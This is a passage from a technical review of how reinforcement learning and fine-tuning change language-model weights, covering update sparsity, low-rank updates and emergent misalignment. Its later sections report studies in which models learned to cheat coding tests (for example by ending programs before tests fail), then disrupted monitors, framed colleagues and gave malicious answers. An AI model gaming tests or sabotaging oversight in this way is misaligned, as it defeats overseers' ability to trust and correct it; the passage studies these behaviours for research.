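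By this test, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The contrast between the two methods therefore remains, but the figures for individual models can change a lot. For two released models, DeepCoder and DeepScaleR, Zhu and colleagues found 45.5% and 53.8% of weights unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the fixed tolerance, reported 70.3% and 77.4%. The tolerance may not explain the whole gap. It can hide a change from one bfloat16 value to another only in weights smaller than about 0.002, and Miahi and Belilovsky's figures suggest that few weights are that small.

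When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as the rounding explanation predicts. Sparsity also falls as training continues. Wu and colleagues observed this in models with 1 and 4 billion weights trained with PPO. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, the decline slowed and sparsity seemed to settle at around 80%. A figure for update sparsity is therefore hard to interpret without the number format, the learning rate and the length of the run.

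### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Their training system accumulates updates in 32 bits, so small updates that kept pushing a weight in the same direction would eventually add up to a visible change. They propose that three "gates" determine which weights visibly change.

The first gate limits the size of each step. RL reweights outputs that the current policy already produces, so one step changes the policy only slightly. Even without a KL penalty, clipping has a similar effect. If the KL divergence between the policies before and after a step is at most K, then for small steps the change in the weights, Δ, satisfies approximately

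‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the step moves. Curvature here means how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which determines where the step goes. With K = 0.0002, a step can be up to 0.02 long in a direction with curvature 1, but up to 0.2 long in one with curvature 0.01. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL therefore changes the weights mostly in directions of low curvature, which leaves the main structure of each weight matrix intact. The inequality only permits longer steps in those directions, so the evidence that RL takes them comes from experiments.

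Measuring curvature directly in large models takes too much computation, so as a substitute the team approximated each weight matrix by its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the approximation "principal weights". RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often. In agents trained with RL for tasks such as planning and web research, the changes also tended to fall outside the principal weights.

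The team also tested which weights RL needs to change. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 320 steps. Training only the principal half of the weights gave an average accuracy of 53.8% on four maths benchmarks, training only the other half gave 55.4%, and training all of them gave 57.4%. This order fits the theory, but the differences are small.

The third gate is rounding, which hides small changes to weights. The threshold a change must exceed to survive rounding is proportional to the size of the weight, so changes to small weights are more likely to show. Rounding alone would produce the preference for small weights, so that preference is weak evidence for the second gate.

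The most direct test of the second gate has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues rotated some weight matrices in two layers of a Qwen3 model, and also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers, without changing the model's outputs. The overlap between the positions of the weights changed in this run and in an unmodified run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high in the others. The positions therefore depend on the base model's weights, but a rotation also alters which weights are small, so the test does not separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding.

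### What the stable locations show

The part of the original finding that has held up best is that different RL runs change overlapping sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights in one block of the network that changed in both runs by the number that changed in either. This ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

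The chance figures hold only if every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change, which rounding makes unrealistic. Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of the weights are small and visibly change in 80% of runs, while the rest change in 15%. Each run would then change 36.7% of the weights, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment. Even if two runs had nothing else in common, about 62% of the weights changed in one would also change in the other, slightly more than the overlap measured in that experiment. A fair baseline would therefore compare weights of similar size.

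Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, provide evidence that depends less on rounding. For each weight w_i, they calculated the Fisher information,

F_i = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂w_i)²],

which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers y to prompts x are to that weight. It requires no rewards. They proved that the expected gradient for a weight is at most √F_i times a factor that depends on the training signal, so weights with little Fisher information get small gradients unless that factor is large.

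Before RL training of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, the 1% of weights with the most Fisher information included 47.4% of those with the largest 1% of gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only 0.1% of the weights, chosen by their initial Fisher information, achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Random subsets of the same size did substantially worse. The base model therefore strongly influences which weights are most effective to train, regardless of rounding.

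This result seems to conflict with the second gate. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL avoids directions of high curvature, yet training only weights with high Fisher information, and so high curvature along their axes, worked very well. However, Fisher information reflects the size of a weight's gradients, while Zhu and colleagues look at which weights visibly change. Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size, so the weights with the largest gradients need not be the ones that visibly change.

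Runs that change the same weights can change them differently. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RL models trained from the same starting model and found that their weight changes were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. Unrelated changes would also be almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, so changing the same weights is not evidence that the runs found the same solution. Merging two RL models lowered accuracy on GSM8K, while merging two supervised models raised it.

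### Unchanged weights and simple behaviour

A simplicity bias concerns the function a model computes, and the number of changed weights is a poor guide to that function. Shenfeld and colleagues' 16-bit and 32-bit models performed equally well, although only the 16-bit models had sparse updates. In the rotation experiment, the unmodified and rotated models computed the same function before training, but RL changed weights at different positions in them.

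Many different weight settings compute the same function, so a model's weights can change a great deal without changing its behaviour. A sparse update can also involve many weights. If RL leaves 95% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model unchanged, it still changes 350 million of them, which is more than enough to store a complicated set of new responses. Training may also have changed a weight whose 16-bit value stayed the same, because the 32-bit copy can move almost halfway to the next 16-bit value before the rounded value changes.

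## How few directions a reinforcement-learning update needs

An update can be simple by changing few weights or by having low rank. The rank of a matrix of weight changes is the number of independent directions in it. A rank-1 change responds to a single pattern in the layer's input and always moves the layer's output along the same line. If RL needed only a few such directions, its updates would have short descriptions even if they altered every weight.

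Published measurements of how many directions an RL update needs seem to conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices of four models had, on average, 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. But *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that one direction per matrix reproduces almost all of RL's benefit.

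### Strong directions and long tails

Both results can be true because rank counts every direction equally, however weak it is. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix in which every entry is 1 has rank 1, and its energy, the sum of its squared entries, is 1,000,000. Adding independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to each entry raises the energy by only about 10,000. The original direction still accounts for 99% of the energy, but the rank rises to 1,000.

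With more noise, the original direction can hold little of the energy and still stand out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, its energy is about 25 million, and the original direction holds only 4% of the total. The original direction is still more than three times as strong as any other, because the noise energy is spread over all 1,000 directions.

Real updates look more like the second matrix. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares several measures on the same updates. One counts the directions that are at least 1% as strong as the strongest. Another, the stable rank, divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction. The stable rank is about 1 for the first noisy matrix above, 25 for the second and 250 for noise alone. The table gives averages for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and shows the first two measures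 as percentages of the maximum rank.

| Training data | Directions counted (%) | Stable rank (%) | Energy in the strongest direction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions with answers | 97.3 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 96.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Preferences, half of them swapped | 96.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Text with scrambled word order | 94.1 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| None (random noise) | 99.6 | 43.6 | 0.6 |

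Every update is far more concentrated than noise when measured by stable rank, although it looks almost like noise when measured by the count of directions. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models, including one pair whose models differed by a stage of RL. Rounding may account for many of the weak directions in that pair, so it may also have raised the ranks Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

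A concentrated update does not show that the model has learned something simple and useful. Randomly swapped preferences give the model nothing to learn, but training on them produced an update with the same shape as training on real preferences. Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update.

### What one direction recovers

Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of each update matrix, scaled it to the length of the full update (the square root of the update's energy) and added it to the base model. Across a range of models and RL algorithms, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The share of the accuracy gain they kept is lower, but often only slightly. If RL raised a model's score from 60% to 80%, for example, 99.17% of the final accuracy would be 79.3%, which keeps about 97% of the gain.

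The strongest direction must be stretched to work. For DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it had only 19.3% of the full update's length (about 4% of its energy), so it had to be made about five times as long. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also reports that the direction is too weak to have an effect without rescaling. In models that reason about images, the rescaled direction can even beat the full update. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that the rescaled direction scored 81.0 on one benchmark, compared with 76.7 for the full update. Amplifying the full update by the same factors gave only 77.6, so the direction matters as well as the length.

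The result also holds in Kuhn poker, a simple game with very few cards. Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights by having it play the game against itself. The trained model won 65% of its games against another language model, and the version with one direction per matrix won 62%.

On MATH-500, the strongest direction of the supervised fine-tuning update recovered only 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy, compared with 100% for DAPO. The same base model scored 62% on these problems after 5% of an RL run, so stretching the direction must have damaged abilities the model already had. The supervised update was about 1,000 times as long as the DAPO update. Putting all of that length into one direction changes the model much more drastically, so the contrast may reflect the size of the updates as well as how many directions they need.

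Researchers disagree about how the strongest direction develops during training. Cai and colleagues found that it changes almost linearly, which allowed them to predict the final model from early checkpoints. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found that straight-line predictions were poor for more than half of the updates, although the strongest direction became more dominant as training went on.

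### Restricting the update in advance

Removing weak directions after training leaves open whether training needed them along the way. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this problem by limiting the rank from the start. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update:

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed constant. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 1, then B is a column of 4,096 numbers and A is a row of 4,096. Training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

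Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL on maths problems, even at rank 1. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their maths. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. But in supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset held more information than they could store.

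Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. Its update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions (usually two) of the pretrained matrix W. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six maths benchmarks after GRPO, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

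| Model | Before RL | Smallest update tested | A few hundred parameters | About 100,000 parameters | All weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training only thirteen parameters gave the second model about two thirds of the gain from full RL. Larger models generally needed fewer parameters to come close to their best score. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models.

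The best-known result is a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters. But the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any RL in the evaluation behind the table, so much of the 15-point gain could come from adapting to the prompt or the answer format rather than from better reasoning. The gains on harder benchmarks are better evidence of improved reasoning, though all are in maths.

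### When low-rank training falls short

Other experiments have not reproduced the match between LoRA and full RL. Tian, Li and Wang (2026), in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models on competition maths. LoRA trailed full RL on MATH-500 for all five, scoring 65.7% against 75.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and 17.7% against 34.7% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, which adds small attention and feedforward branches to each layer, came closer to full RL on every model. They used a default learning rate for all the adapters, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But the results suggest that the arrangement of the trained parameters matters as well as their number.

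More directions can also make LoRA perform worse. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on difficult maths problems, using the same recipe at every rank.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Two other kinds of adapter, DoRA and QuanTA, remained stable over a wider range of settings. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and QuanTA builds a high-rank update from a chain of small tensors. The best QuanTA score was 84.0%. But Kazakov and Javat tested DoRA only up to rank 64, so they do not show whether it stays stable at the ranks where LoRA collapsed.

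The collapse looks like a failure of optimisation, because full training allows every direction that LoRA does and did not collapse. The failed high-rank adapters also had most of their energy in relatively few directions, even though more were available. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at high rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to a combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule, training length and other settings.

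### Robot models

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied models that produce a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in a few steps. In the timestep modules, which encode the current refinement step for the rest of the network, 6 to 30 directions held 95% of an RL update's energy, compared with 250 to 650 for updates from imitating demonstrations. In the attention and feedforward layers, RL updates still spanned many directions.

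The timestep modules also accounted for most of the improvement. RL raised the average success rate from 60.8% to 86.3%. Keeping only the changes to the timestep modules gave 80.9%, and keeping only the other changes gave 66.6%. One model, GR00T N1.5, was an exception, reaching 90.3% with the full update but only 61.3% with the timestep modules alone.

The low rank seems to come from training on only a few distinct timesteps, not from learning by reward. Ordinary imitation trains the modules on timesteps from a continuous range, whereas RL uses only the few steps that the robot actually takes. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation to the same few steps, its updates also had low rank. This is plausible because each example changes a weight matrix by the product of an output error and an input, so if a layer receives only three different inputs, plain gradient descent can change it along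 at most three directions.

The timestep modules never receive the image or the instruction, so changing them shifts the network's internal signals by the same amount in every situation. The robot still responds to what it sees because the rest of the network processes the image. A very simple update can therefore improve a policy that remains complicated.

### The length of an update given the base model

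A low-rank update can take far fewer bits to describe than a sparse one. Suppose RL changes 5% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model. If the positions of the changed weights follow no pattern, listing them takes about 0.286 bits per weight in the model, or 2 billion bits in total, not counting the new values. A rank-1 adapter for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers, which take 48 million bits at 16 bits each. The 13 numbers in TinyLoRA take 208 bits, also at 16 bits each.

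These figures are upper limits on the complexity of the trained policy given the base model and the training method. The complexity of the whole policy satisfies

K(policy) ≤ K(base model) + K(update | base model) + c,

where c is a constant that covers the method. The base model could contribute up to 112 billion bits (7 billion weights of 16 bits each), so a short update does not make the policy as a whole simple.

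An update with a short description can have a large effect by selecting behaviour the base model already has. Suppose a model guesses the answer to 90% of problems and works through the other 10% step by step. Adding 4.4 to the score for working step by step multiplies the odds of doing so by about 81, which reverses the percentages. The update has to specify only that one number, even if the step-by-step method itself would take a long description.

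Cai and colleagues found some direct evidence for this kind of selection. When they gave the base model the first 20 tokens of an answer from the version with one direction per matrix, it continued almost as successfully as the fully trained model. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that RL mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. This leaves open whether RL also adds abilities. Their models already solved a third or more of the test problems on average, so the results do not show how long an update would have to be for a wholly new skill.

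These experiments also do not establish that RL favours short updates. The researchers imposed the low rank, whereas unrestricted RL produces updates with a long tail of weak directions. To demonstrate a simplicity bias, the researchers would have to show that unrestricted training favours behaviours with short updates over equally rewarding ones that need longer updates.

### How much information rewards supply

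Thinking Machines Lab offers a reason to expect short updates to be enough. In a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the update from one episode is

G = S × Adv,

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of what the model did and Adv is the advantage, which measures how much better the reward was than expected. S depends on the model and its own sampled output. Only Adv carries new information about the reward, so an episode can supply no more information about what earns rewards than the entropy of Adv. If the reward is simply success or failure, this is at most about 1 bit. It is 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time, and zero if it never succeeds. A supervised example supplies roughly 1 bit per token, or 1,000 bits for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

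In one of the lab's maths experiments, the model gave 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At 1 bit per answer, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter has about ten times that many parameters. But a model can learn far less than this limit allows. TinyLoRA's training on GSM8K used about 90,000 answers, so the rewards could have supplied over 400 times as many bits as its 13 parameters can hold.

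The argument does not limit the rank of an update. S differs from one sampled answer to the next, so the weights can move in many directions that carry no information about the reward. The argument also allows complicated behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million episodes, which at one bit per episode is enough to specify a very elaborate policy. The limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an agent that also learns to predict its observations can gain much more information from each episode.

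*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how many bits adapters can store by training them on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 options, so it contained 704 bits. Random text has no pattern to learn, so if the trained model could encode a sequence in fewer bits, the saving had to come from memory. LoRA stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold 6 million bits, almost 20 times what the rewards could have supplied in the maths experiment.

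An adapter on a network with random weights stored about as much information as one on a pretrained network, once training could also adjust the scale of its output scores. Pretraining therefore does not seem to increase how much arbitrary information an adapter can store. It more likely helps RL by making useful behaviours reachable with a small change to the network.

Tan and colleagues then trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. At equal accuracy, the supervised version stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the GRPO version. The researchers also planted secret numbers in the answers to some examples. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. Under GRPO, the model rarely or never produced a secret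 that could earn a reward, and a larger adapter would not change that.

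## Whether fine-tuning prefers general behaviour to narrow behaviour

To find out which behaviours fine-tuning favours, researchers need two that fit the same training data equally well. Emergent misalignment provides such a pair. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before would have fitted the training examples just as well.

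The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48. In the original tests, training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, produced almost no broad misalignment.

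### Efficiency and stability

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the weights, and stable if noise in the weights raises the loss only a little.

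Both properties affect how often random changes to the pretrained weights would produce a solution. Suppose the solution lies at a distance ‖Δ‖ from those weights, in a region of volume V where the model behaves in nearly the same way. If the random changes are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the regions are small compared with σ, then

P(general) / P(narrow) ≈ (V_g / V_n) × exp[(‖Δ_n‖² − ‖Δ_g‖²) / 2σ²],

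where g stands for general and n for narrow. Efficiency makes ‖Δ‖ smaller, and stability usually makes V larger. With equal volumes, distances of 1.0 and 1.5, and σ = 0.1, the general solution is about 10^27 times as probable. Gradient descent need not follow these odds, but it starts at the pretrained weights, so it may well reach the nearer solution first.

This is among the most direct tests of which solutions fine-tuning favours in a language model, because the general and narrow solutions share the same base model and bad examples. However, the evidence is mostly from supervised training, and distance and stability both depend on the base model. A general behaviour also need not have a short description, since malice has one only for a model that already represents it.

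Ordinary fine-tuning finds the general solution, so researchers have to add something to the training to get the narrow one. Kaczér and colleagues, for example, added a KL penalty to the loss, calculating the divergence from the original model on the training examples. They also tried adding 5% benign data, choosing answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, with one run per setting.

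| Bad training data | General questions: plain | KL penalty | Benign data | Same domain: plain | KL penalty | Benign data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90%, but it also cut the behaviour in the trained domain by 31% to 62%, because it discouraged change there too. Applying the penalty to unrelated prompts should reduce this conflict. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven methods and found that a KL penalty on separate alignment data outperformed more sophisticated methods, although a trade-off with the trained skill remained.

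With the selected benign data, the model behaved as badly as before in the trained domain but almost normally on general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, and a few hundred extra examples are enough to reach it. But it may not last. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying only how the learning rate changed during training, to look for a better-behaved solution. According to the abstract of their paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, none of 29 learning-rate schedules combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on general questions. The preference for the general solution is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular schedule,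 at least for this model and dataset.

### How far the bad behaviour spreads

Even the general solution does not affect every question equally. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal signals before fine-tuning to predict where misalignment would appear afterwards. They recorded these signals for 822 test prompts and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

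The −0.73 figure probably overstates how predictable single prompts are, because the team averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to misbehave. But open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code.

The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote several datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. On average, the code versions produced about half as much broad misalignment as the advice versions. This suggests that how broadly a model generalises from its training examples depends on more than their meaning.

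Mixing benign data into the training set can also lead a model to learn a more complicated solution than the narrow one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for answers as a Python string. The questions were still about wishes, boredom and making money, so the model had learned to misbehave on many topics when the format resembled its training data.

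Fine-tuning on a mixture of recipes had a similar effect. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe dishes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. Kaczér and colleagues varied the format of their general questions but did not match the topics to the training data, so some of their apparently narrow models may also have learned a conditional behaviour. Fine-tuning determines both the breadth of the bad behaviour and the range of conditions that trigger it, and a test of only one can miss the other.

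### Ready-made characters

One explanation for the spread is that fine-tuning selects among characters the model learned in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

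Suppose the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than malicious. Suppose also that an honest assistant leaves a hidden flaw in one coding task out of 1,000, and a malicious one in one out of two. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 500, so two examples bring them to about 250 to 1 in favour. If the user asks for insecure code, an honest assistant and a malicious one would both write it, so the odds do not change. This would explain why the teaching examples did so little harm.

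A third character, malicious about code but kind otherwise, fits the flawed examples as well as the fully malicious one does. Adding more such examples therefore doesn't change the odds between these two characters, which stay as they were in the base model's prior. On this account, fine-tuning produces the general behaviour because people who sabotage code but are otherwise kind are rare in the pretraining text. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, equal rewards leave the odds between two outputs unchanged.

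Causal evidence supports part of this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal signals into separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

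Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, he compared the internal signals for identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Across four unrelated domains, these differences lay largely along the same few directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

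However, removing the directions also abolished the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not isolate what makes the behaviour generalise. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether the structure came from pretraining. Nadaf also found no unusually flat direction in the weights associated with this structure. Total curvature there was about seven times that of a random comparison, so small weight changes have large effects on behaviour. This could help explain why the general solution is efficient, but it does not support the idea that the solution is stable because it lies along a flat direction.

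Li and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning switches the model to a single bad character. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the internal signals of each fine-tuned model. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. When they told a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, its maliciousness did not depend on distance from the training data. These results count against a single character but are compatible with several that appear in different contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest.

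*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This erosion seems to explain only part of the effect. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, training on secure code raised misalignment on general questions from 0.1% to 1.3%, about a third of the level that insecure code produced, but training on good medical advice did not raise it at all. Wang and colleagues also found that training on bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as much as the ordinary version. Loss of good behaviour may still contribute, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some internal features become less active in misaligned models and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

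Some attempts to reproduce the original result have failed in part. Nadaf's models gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the expected order. A personal blog post, *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, reports that a Qwen coding model collapsed into writing code instead of becoming misaligned.

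### Learning from rewards

Emergent misalignment can also arise in RL. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using RL that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. Training in many of these domains made the model broadly misaligned. They argue that, because a reward carries so little information, general misalignment must be "easy to specify" for the model.

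The starting model mattered more in RL than in supervised training. RL caused substantially more misalignment in a version of o3-mini that had no safety training than in the ordinary version. One would expect this if RL can reinforce only behaviour that the model already sometimes produces.

These rewards directly favoured bad advice. Anthropic studied a more realistic case, where the tests that scored a model's code were flawed, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the team told the model about ways to cheat the tests, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training text. It then trained the model with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production systems. Models that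 learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that cheating is no longer evidence of a bad character. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment in 2026 with open models of 7 to 120 billion weights. They used programming problems with three known ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. In one setting, the instructions described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about the cheats only from roughly 70,000 invented documents. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses after RL without a KL penalty. It includes some of the most misaligned runs from the first setting and every run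 that learned to cheat from the second.

| Source of knowledge | Model | Free-form questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Olmo 7B | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Instructions | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Instructions | Olmo 32B | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
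| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Most of the misalignment appeared on two tests, and the models showed little of it on the free-form questions with which Betley and colleagues discovered the phenomenon. Some of it may also have been unrelated to cheating. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before RL began, which Anthropic had not observed. Compared with the same RL with cheating made impossible, the increase was significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model also became more misaligned.

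The replication did not reproduce the benefit of changed instructions either. Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six versions of the instructions, and misalignment on the two sensitive tests was highest with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's result, because each version was run only once and with a KL penalty that may itself have reduced misalignment.

Inoculation can also leave a conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly, using prompts that included instructions to do so. When the same instructions accompanied unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. Instructions with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning caused no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. RL also trains on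 a model's own outputs, so it might leave fewer such triggers, but a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights did not show the same benefit from training on its own answers.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their results were inconsistent because memorising three cheats is simpler than learning a general tendency to seek reward. With many different cheats, the general tendency might become the simpler solution, much as more data favours the more complex policy in the gridworld. But the model could also just memorise more cheats. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with real coding tasks, models that learned to cheat became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. None of these RL studies trained a model to cheat only on code and compared its efficiency and stability with those of a broadly misaligned model, so the preference that Soligo and colleagues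 measured has not been tested in RL.
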